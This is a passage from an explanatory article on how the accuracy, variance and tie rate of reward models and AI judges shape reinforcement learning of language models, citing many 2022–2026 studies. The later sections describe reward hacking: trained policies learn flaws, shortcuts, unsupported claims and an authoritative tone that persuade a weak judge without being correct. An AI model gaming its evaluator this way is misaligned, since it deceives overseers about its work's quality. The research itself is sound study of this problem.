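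The gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards. The Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. The upward and downward pushes from random rewards would otherwise cancel out, but this imbalance makes the model more likely to write what it already tended to write. In this Qwen model, that includes reasoning written as code, which helps it solve problems.

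*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest of the text exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly created problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Neither explanation covers all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the clipping effect is too small to carry a learning signal, and that random rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the gains depend on how well a model's existing skills suit the task. It also found gains from random rewards on tasks where contamination did not explain them. In all these accounts, random rewards bring out an ability the model already had, so the gains are not evidence that it learned from the judge.

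### What cleaner labels changed

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the incorrect labels that Shao and colleagues had used. These were answers by the Qwen model that an automatic checker had marked wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the answer key listed only one, and the checker sometimes failed to recognise the same answer in a different form.

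Zhu and Kang then used GPT-5 Pro to find all the valid answers to each problem and removed the 16.4% of labels that turned out to be correct. They trained the same Qwen model on the remaining 12,769 problems. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct labels, 10.0 points lower on AIME problems and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. Rewarding only the format worked at least as well as rewarding incorrect answers.

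Cleaning the labels showed more clearly that wrong ones hurt training, but training on them still produced some gains. The original results imply a 5-point gap on MATH-500 between training on correct and incorrect labels, and the cleaned data gave a 9-point gap. Averaged over the benchmarks, the policy trained on incorrect labels still beat its starting model on the first attempt. When both had several attempts at each problem, the trained policy scored up to 6.1 points lower, so training had made it more consistent without enabling it to solve more problems.

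The average loss grew with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points when all were wrong. Zhu and Kang also tried five modified versions of GRPO with 50% wrong labels, including one designed to correct for noise, which they gave the true error rate. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

They also tested random answer keys, such as a whole number between 1 and 1,000. The policy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level, whereas Shao and colleagues' random rewards, in effect a coin toss for each answer, had raised it. With a random key, by contrast, almost every answer gets zero reward, and the rare answer that matches gets a very large advantage (3.9 in a group of 16). Such matches may have taught the policy to guess.

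To study the errors people make in ordinary annotation work, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. They checked 600 training examples by hand and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones.

### Errors that stay with a prompt

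In the experiments of Rad and Plesner and their colleagues, the flips changed each time a prompt came up, whereas a wrong answer key is wrong every time. Zhu and Kang make a similar objection to Lv and colleagues' flips, because most automatic checkers apply fixed rules and repeat their errors.

Suppose the policy answers 17 × 6 with "102" half the time, "112" 30% of the time and "96" 20% of the time. A judge that flips each verdict with 40% probability, as in learning theory's random classification noise, accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. $J$ is therefore 0.2, and training makes "102" more likely. If the judge is instead a checker whose answer key lists "112", it rejects every correct answer and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.6. If the key lists "7", the checker rejects every answer, and $J$ is zero.

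An average over prompts hides this difference. A judge whose verdicts are flipped at random 40% of the time has a $J$ of 0.2 on every prompt. A judge with wrong keys on 40% of the prompts, with a $J$ of −0.6 on those and 1 on the rest, has an average $J$ of 0.36. The second judge has the higher average, but if the policy learned each prompt separately, it would end up wrong on 40% of the prompts with that judge and right on all of them with the first.

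Incomplete unit tests make repeated errors, but they accept every correct program, so TPR is 1 and $J$ cannot fall below zero. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied such gaps in the tests that accompany a public set of Python problems. The gaps inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. A wrong reference answer is more harmful because it leads the judge to reject the right answer as well as accept a wrong one.

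Accuracy is again a poor guide here. *Checking the Checkers* describes a method that uses the policy's own most common answer as the reference. At the start of training, only 37% of these references were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct. When the policy's most common answer is wrong, its other answers are usually wrong too, and the checker rightly rejects them. But on those prompts the checker also accepts the wrong reference answer and rejects any correct one, so $J$ is negative. The method still raised a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. It could hardly have done so if training on each prompt affected only the policy's answers to that prompt.

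### Wrong labels the policy can and cannot produce

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of wrong label. An active noisy label is a wrong answer that the policy sometimes gives. The checker rewards it, so training makes it more common. An inactive noisy label is a wrong answer that the policy never gives. Every answer then gets zero reward, so the prompt contributes nothing to training. In the example above, "112" is an active noisy label and "7" is an inactive one.

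Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems with different shares of wrong labels. For inactive noise, they used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced the correct label with a wrong answer that the model had just given. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8 before training.

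| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90% inactive labels, the policy could learn from only 80 problems, but it still improved by 11.4 points. With 90% active labels, it scored lower after training than before. At lower noise levels, the two kinds of noise had similar effects on mathematics, but active noise did more harm on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. With 50% wrong labels, the average score on those three benchmarks was 57.2 for inactive noise and 49.1 for active noise.

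Lost data alone can't explain the inactive column. The score dropped by 5.8 points as the number of usable problems fell from 720 to 560, then by only 2.5 more points as it fell to 80. Differences between training runs may account for some of this pattern. The active condition is harsher than a real wrong answer key, because the wrong label always changes to match what the policy currently writes. A real key stays the same, so it becomes inactive if the policy stops giving the wrong answer it contains.

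The policy also improved on the mislabelled problems early in training. With 50% active noise, its most common answer became correct on over 60% of problems, whether their labels were right or wrong. Later, it fell behind on the mislabelled ones. Yang and colleagues explain the early gains by the fact that all prompts share the same parameters, so learning to solve one problem can help with another. In their analysis, correct answers gain on the mislabelled prompts as long as the share of wrong labels is below

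$$\frac{\gamma\,G_c}{\gamma\,G_c+G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled prompts, and $\gamma$ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled prompt helps on a mislabelled one. If $G_c = G_n$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the limit is one third. The result also requires the correct answer to be more probable than the wrong label at the start.

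The early gains make it possible to repair some labels during training. Yang and colleagues replace a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and was also the most common in earlier rounds. At 50% noise, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 when the noise was inactive and from 35.5 to 41.9 when it was active. At 90% active noise, it raised the score by only 3.4 points, because the policy did not become reliable enough to correct its labels.

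### Why some models tolerate more

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared how well different models tolerate active noise. They replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer, using only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts.

Most models trained with up to 30% wrong labels performed almost as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models did noticeably worse in those subjects once 50% of the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on graph puzzles. Qwen's training data contained a lot of mathematics, while graph puzzles are rare in such data, so the amount of relevant pretraining seems to matter more than the model family.

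These findings are more compatible with Zhu and Kang's than the two papers' conclusions suggest. A Qwen model can keep most of its gain and still end several points below one trained on clean labels. Under Yang and colleagues' formula, a model could tolerate 70% wrong labels only if each correctly labelled prompt helped the mislabelled ones more than twice as much as a wrong label harmed them. That condition seems demanding, and the tolerance is easier to explain if part of the gain comes from abilities the model already had, as with random rewards.

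The Llama models fitted wrong labels almost as quickly as correct ones. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check whether the reasoning in the policy's correct answers supported the final result. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported the result much less often than Qwen's. A model that can reach the rewarded answer without valid reasoning can easily memorise a wrong one, and memorising it does not help the model solve other problems.

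To test whether preparation could change this, Rahman and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. The model then improved substantially during reinforcement learning in which 70% of the labels were wrong. A version trained only on the worked solutions made no meaningful progress, and one trained on the mathematical text and then on final solutions without the reasoning made only modest gains. Meta's own instruction-tuned version did not improve at all under the same noise.

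## Why an accurate judge can teach little

A judge that rejects every answer teaches the policy nothing, even if it is right about 95% of them. More capable judges can have the same problem, because GRPO updates the policy using only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. If a judge gives eight good essays 8 points each, every score may be correct, but the policy gets no update.

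With a perfect checker that gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, this happens more often as the policy gets better. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, all eight answers in a group receive the same reward with probability

$$p^8+(1-p)^8$$

This is below 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% while a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on right-or-wrong rewards.

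### Reward variance

A judge's scores can also differ too little to be useful. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this with reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the answers that the policy writes to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the judge's score for it, and $\bar r$ is the average score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure their variance. Scores of 0.9 for "102" and 0.1 for "112" rank the two answers the same way as scores of 0.501 and 0.500. If the policy writes each answer half the time, the reward variance is 0.16 with the first pair of scores and 0.00000025 with the second.

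A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer, which sets how likely that answer is, and training raises the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. The push on each number is then $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$. If $q(y)$ is an answer's true quality and $\bar q$ the policy's average quality, then with a learning rate of 1,

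$$\frac{d\bar q}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)\;\le\;\operatorname{sd}(r)\,\operatorname{sd}(q)$$

where sd is the standard deviation over the policy's answers. However accurate the judge is, the policy cannot improve faster than this limit. If the judge's scores are squeezed into a range a hundredth as wide, the limit is a hundredth as high.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models in general. To raise true quality by a given amount, training needs time at least proportional to $\operatorname{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\operatorname{Var}(r)$ is the average reward variance at the start. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. They call the objective flat when the variance is low, because small changes to the policy hardly affect its average reward.

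They also prove that, for the simple kind of policy above, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. Suppose there are 100 possible answers. One reward model ranks them all correctly, but training with it is slow because its scores differ only in the sixth decimal place. Another gives the best answer 1 and all the others almost 0, in reverse order of quality. It ranks only 99 of the 4,950 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 2%, but training with it quickly makes the best answer more likely.

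The result concerns the speed of training. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently poor training signals. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to fast training and others to slow training. In best-of-$N$ selection, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose judge A gives a high score only to one good answer, and judge B only to another. A policy that sometimes writes A's preferred answer but almost never B's will learn quickly from A and hardly at all from B. The reverse may be true for another policy, so no ranking of judges can be right for every policy.

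### Training with a perfectly accurate judge

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback prompts. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the standard of true quality. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half the prompts, which reduces the variance but leaves every ranking correct. They put all the judges' scores on a common scale.

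| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true quality) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

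The compressed judge improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate judges did. For roughly the first pass through the prompts, even training on true quality worked less well than training on one of the learned reward models. With longer training, the gains from the learned models levelled off sooner than those from true quality. The common scale gives each judge a total variance of about 1, so ArmoRM's reward variance of 0.256 means about three quarters of the variation in its scores was between prompts. Those differences don't help a policy choose between answers to the same prompt.

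After half a pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only six judges, one of them designed to be slow. In four variations of the experiment, the correlation with variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41. The combined measure had a higher correlation in all four, though in one it reached only 0.29.

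The compressed judge would probably do much better with GRPO. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a related method that compares each reward with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, and this division would almost completely undo a multiplication by 0.001. But the division cannot create a difference between equal scores, and it enlarges noise along with real differences.

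Razin and colleagues also compared four public reward models as judges for several policies. The best judge for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that they had fine-tuned scored only 74.5 on RewardBench, while two of the others scored 88.4 and 90.9. The judge that scored 90.9 was best for Meta's instruction-tuned version of the model. The judge with the highest reward variance for both policies was the least accurate. Policies trained with it gained the most in its own scores but among the least in true quality.

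### True-or-false verdicts and ratings

If ties waste training data, a judge that gives finer scores should train better policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026). Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the answer met. In one condition, the judge marked each criterion true or false. In the other, it rated how well the answer met each criterion from 0 to 10. Two answers that each partly met a criterion would both get "false" in the first condition, but could get 3 and 6 in the second.

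A judge's tie rate, the share of answer pairs in a group that have equal rewards, measures how well the judge separates answers. Suppose eight answers receive rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The six equal rewards form $6\times5/2=15$ tied pairs out of $8\times7/2=28$, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The group still provides a training signal because its rewards are not all the same. The uniformity rate separately measures how often all the rewards in a group are equal.

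Zhang and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the uniformity rate in seven. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained policy on two sets of questions. Policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. The table shows those eight, with average scores out of 100 and standard deviations over repeated runs.

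| Policy | Test | True or false | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HealthBench | 15.8 ± 1.4 | 16.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Medicine | 28.0 ± 0.5 | 28.5 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ResearchQA | 38.3 ± 0.5 | 40.2 ± 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RaR-Science | 33.4 ± 0.6 | 34.9 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench | 26.1 ± 0.4 | 26.9 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Medicine | 32.1 ± 0.4 | 32.6 ± 0.5 |
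| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 55.7 ± 0.7 | 58.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | RaR-Science | 52.2 ± 0.7 | 52.0 ± 1.1 |

Many of the differences are small. In 11 of the 16 comparisons, the gap between the averages was no larger than the larger of the two standard deviations. Of the other five, four favoured ratings and one favoured true-or-false verdicts. If the format made no difference, ratings would still be ahead in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is less likely to be due to chance, but each policy took two tests on related questions, so even those eight comparisons are not independent.

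Ratings were not consistently more accurate than true-or-false verdicts. Zhang and colleagues checked both against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings were less accurate in all four combinations of policy and subject, although training on them usually produced the better policy. With the smaller judge, ratings were more accurate in three of the four. However, the two formats need different measures of accuracy. A wrong true-or-false verdict counts as a full error, while a rating that is one point off counts as a tenth of an error.

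Fewer ties may not be why the policies were better. With true-or-false verdicts, only 3 to 8% of groups were uniform, so ratings could have broken the ties in few groups. When GPT-OSS-20B judged medical answers without explaining its verdicts, one policy's tie rate rose from 35% to 69%, and its share of uniform groups rose from 6% to 39%. Yet the policy scored 26.2 and 32.3 on the two medical tests, practically the same as the 26.1 and 32.1 it scored when the judge explained its verdicts first.

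### Criteria that separate the answers

The wording of the criteria can also determine whether a judge's verdicts differ between answers. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite broad questions to make them easier to grade. Without further guidance, the model turned a question about safe testosterone levels into one about the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria for the new question. Those verdicts may have been right, but the policy could learn nothing from them because they were all the same. When the model started from key points in good answers, its new question described a patient's case, and 10 of the 13 criteria separated the four answers.

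The team then kept only questions on which the policy met 20 to 50% of the criteria before training. Without this filter, the trained policy scored 69.7 instead of 76.5 on difficult prompts from the ArenaHard benchmark. The filter removes questions that are too easy or too hard to separate answers, but it may also remove badly written criteria, so smaller differences in reward between answers may not explain the whole drop.

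With suitable criteria, the size of the judge mattered little. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy with three different judges and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the results:

| Judge during training | ArenaHard, difficult prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (legal reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.9 | 38.5 | 42.8 |
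| Qwen3-235B | 71.2 | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.4 | 37.6 | 41.3 |

The differences between the judges are too small to rank them, but the smallest judge was clearly competitive. Sonnet 4.6 had no advantage even though it also graded the trained policies. As in the medical study, the criteria probably made the task easier for the smallest judge. A judge does not need to know the physics to check whether an answer says that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding.

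### When differences in score are only noise

Reward variance is useful only if the higher scores go to better answers. A judge that tosses a coin to accept or reject each answer has the highest variance possible with scores of 0 and 1, but its Youden's index is zero. Rad and colleagues showed that the average update is zero when the index is zero.

Adding noise to a good judge's scores also raises their variance without making them more useful. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often such noise gives an answer's advantage the wrong sign. If an answer's true quality is one standard deviation above the group's average, and the noise is normally distributed with the same standard deviation as true quality, the answer's advantage is positive about 84% of the time. If the noise's standard deviation is five times as large, the variance of the scores is 13 times as high, but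 the advantage is positive only about 58% of the time.

GRPO amplifies small scoring errors because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If eight equally good answers should all score 0.800 but noise changes one score to 0.801, that answer gets as large an advantage as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this an illusory advantage and describes how it leads image generators to exploit their reward models. When answers are equally good, a judge therefore gives the most useful signal by scoring them equally.

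Finer scores can do harm even when they are correct. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied partial credit for mediocre answers in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and these earn rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. In the simple model above, the push towards the mediocre answer is $0.30\times1.24=0.372$, and the push towards the excellent one is $0.01\times1.44=0.014$. The policy soon writes the mediocre answer almost every time, so its rewards hardly vary and learning stalls. If the judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, only the excellent answer gains probability.

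Shang and colleagues found the same effect when they used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy, both kinds of reward tended to work well. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing rewards failed, which can happen if the model almost never follows both instructions by chance.

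## How training turns a useful judge into a misleading one

Developers test a judge on answers that exist before training, but training changes the answers. The policy learns to write more of whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers, so the judge can become less accurate even though it hasn't changed.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, 45% are plainly wrong, and 5% are wrong but convincing. The judge accepts correct answers 90% of the time, always accepts convincing errors, and never accepts plain errors. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{sr}$, where $r$ is the answer's chance of acceptance and $s$ is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The best policy has this form when training balances reward against drift from the starting model. In the table, $J$ is Youden's index, the judge's acceptance rate for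 correct answers minus its rate for wrong ones.

| Strength $s$ | Correct | Plainly wrong | Convincing but wrong | Accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 79% | 12% | 10% | 80% | 0.45 |
| 4.4 | 85% | 1% | 13% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 20 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 94% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 98% | −0.10 |

The judge accepts more answers in each successive row, but the share of correct answers peaks at 85%, exactly where $J$ reaches zero, and then falls. At the peak, almost all the plain errors are gone, and the judge accepts the remaining wrong answers as often as the correct ones. Its accuracy is still 78%, so accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Convincing errors make up 10% of the accepted answers at the start, 15% at the peak and 86% in the last row.

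Accuracy declines because this judge accepts convincing errors slightly more often than correct answers. If it accepted every correct answer too, accuracy would level off at 91% instead of declining.

### Fixed pairs and fresh verdicts

A policy trained on a fixed set of preference pairs can learn the judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, but it can't test new answers on the judge. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores the policy's new answers during training, so flaws that the judge rewards become more common.

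How quickly this happens depends on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the starting policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. A flaw that appears in 1% of answers and passes 30% of the time earns over three times as many rewards as one that appears in 0.1% and passes 90% of the time. The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the flaw with the highest product spread first in all 12. The flaw that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. The researchers had to plant the flaws in the starting policy because they were so rare naturally.

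Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On these problems, a flawed answer that the judge accepts is often the only accepted answer in its group, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 as Lyu and colleagues calculate it, while each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54 if there are six.

Performance can still decline when a model trains on fixed pairs of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts, using DPO and two related methods. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell, though the largest models declined less. With weak limits on drift, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.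 The loss compares only the two answers in each pair, so a model can lower it while also becoming more likely to give answers that appear in no pair.

Some developers collect new pairs from the policy after each round of DPO, which lets the policy exploit the judge between rounds. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers and trained on the resulting pairs. The original model, as judge, accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. $J$ fell from 0.313 to 0.059. The judge's overall acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

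The answer format in this experiment left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left the policy with many wrong answers to make convincing. When the policy could reason step by step and was right more than three quarters of the time, the gap between how often the judge accepted its answers and how often they were correct was much smaller. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap hardly changed.

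### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers call it overoptimization when a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this systematically in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against the smaller models using reinforcement learning or best-of-$N$ selection.

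They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes its answers than the starting policy did:

$$K=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],\qquad d=\sqrt{K}$$

True quality, counted from the starting policy's level, closely followed one of two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

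The number $\alpha$ measures the early gain, and $\beta$ measures the damage that builds up with distance. In best-of-$N$ selection, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and at twice that distance the gain has fallen to zero. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the policy could move further before its quality declined. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely did better than guessing.

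Overoptimization is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The mildest form, the regressional Goodhart effect, needs only random error. If an answer's score $r$ is its true quality $q$ plus independent noise $z$ with an average of zero, then selecting high scores partly selects lucky noise. When both are normally distributed, the expected quality of an answer with score $r$ is

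$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid r]=\bar q+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(z)}\,(r-\bar q)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average quality. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but a higher score still means higher expected quality.

This effect therefore can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, in which optimization leads the policy to unusual answers whose scores no longer track their quality. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, but a policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them worse. Noise that is neither bounded nor normally distributed could also cause a fall.

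### A weak judge that helped at first

Newer experiments show the same rise and fall with a language model as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read each solution without seeing the correct answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes that said it was right.

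The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level. Training on the judge's votes raised the policy to a peak of 72.6%, well above the judge's own score, while training on true rewards raised it to 77.3%. The judge's votes produced more than half as much improvement as true rewards did.

After the peak, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, which is zero exactly when $J$ is zero, declined steadily. The policy increasingly relied on shortcuts, unsupported claims and an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

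Skill at persuading the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. The gap in reward between training and held-out problems was much smaller with the judge's rewards than with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. A policy may therefore need only a few exploitable problems to learn a trick that works on many.

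### Twelve pairings without a clear gain

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), the judges hardly helped even at the start. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. The judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly they favoured "yes". Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four training runs for each.

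Wang measured the judges' initial quality by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The 12 pairings had AUCs from 0.68 to 0.89.

No pairing gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy on held-out problems at any point in training. The larger policy gained 0.054 with true rewards, so its failure to improve more was due to the judges. The smaller policy gained only 0.022 with true rewards, which is within the noise, so we can't attribute its lack of progress entirely to the judges. But the table for this policy shows that its decline was due to the judges, since with true rewards its accuracy was 33% before training and 32% after 150 steps.

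| Judge | Initial AUC | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | $J$ before | $J$ after, at most | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.37 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.53 | 0.11 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.52 | 0.24 | 30% |
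| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.54 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.64 | 0.53 | 33% |

To count acceptances, Wang set a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers, so $J$ before training is 0.80 minus the false positive rate. After training, a judge can accept at most 100% of correct answers, so $J$ is at most 1 minus the new false positive rate. For the weakest judges, this limit is close to zero. The best judge may have kept much of its value. If it still accepted 80% of correct answers, its $J$ fell to about 0.33.

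The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement whenever $J$ is positive, which these results seem to contradict. But the theory assumes that the judge's error rates are constant, and here they changed within a few dozen steps. The policies did improve in one way at first. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 points. Its accuracy had risen by only 0.4 points under greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step and is the method behind the held-out figures. The policy had become more consistent without learning to solve noticeably more problems. Training with true rewards began in the same way.

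### Is it the judge or the gap?

One explanation is that the damage depends on the judge's quality, because a judge that recognises more errors leaves the policy less to exploit. The other is that it depends on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's. On that view, a wider gap leads the policy to exploit the judge sooner and more heavily, so the same judge would be safer with a less capable policy.

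In Wang's results, the judge's quality appears to predict exploitation better than the gap does. Pairings with a higher initial AUC tended to end with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation for the gap was −0.30 (interval −0.80 to 0.34).

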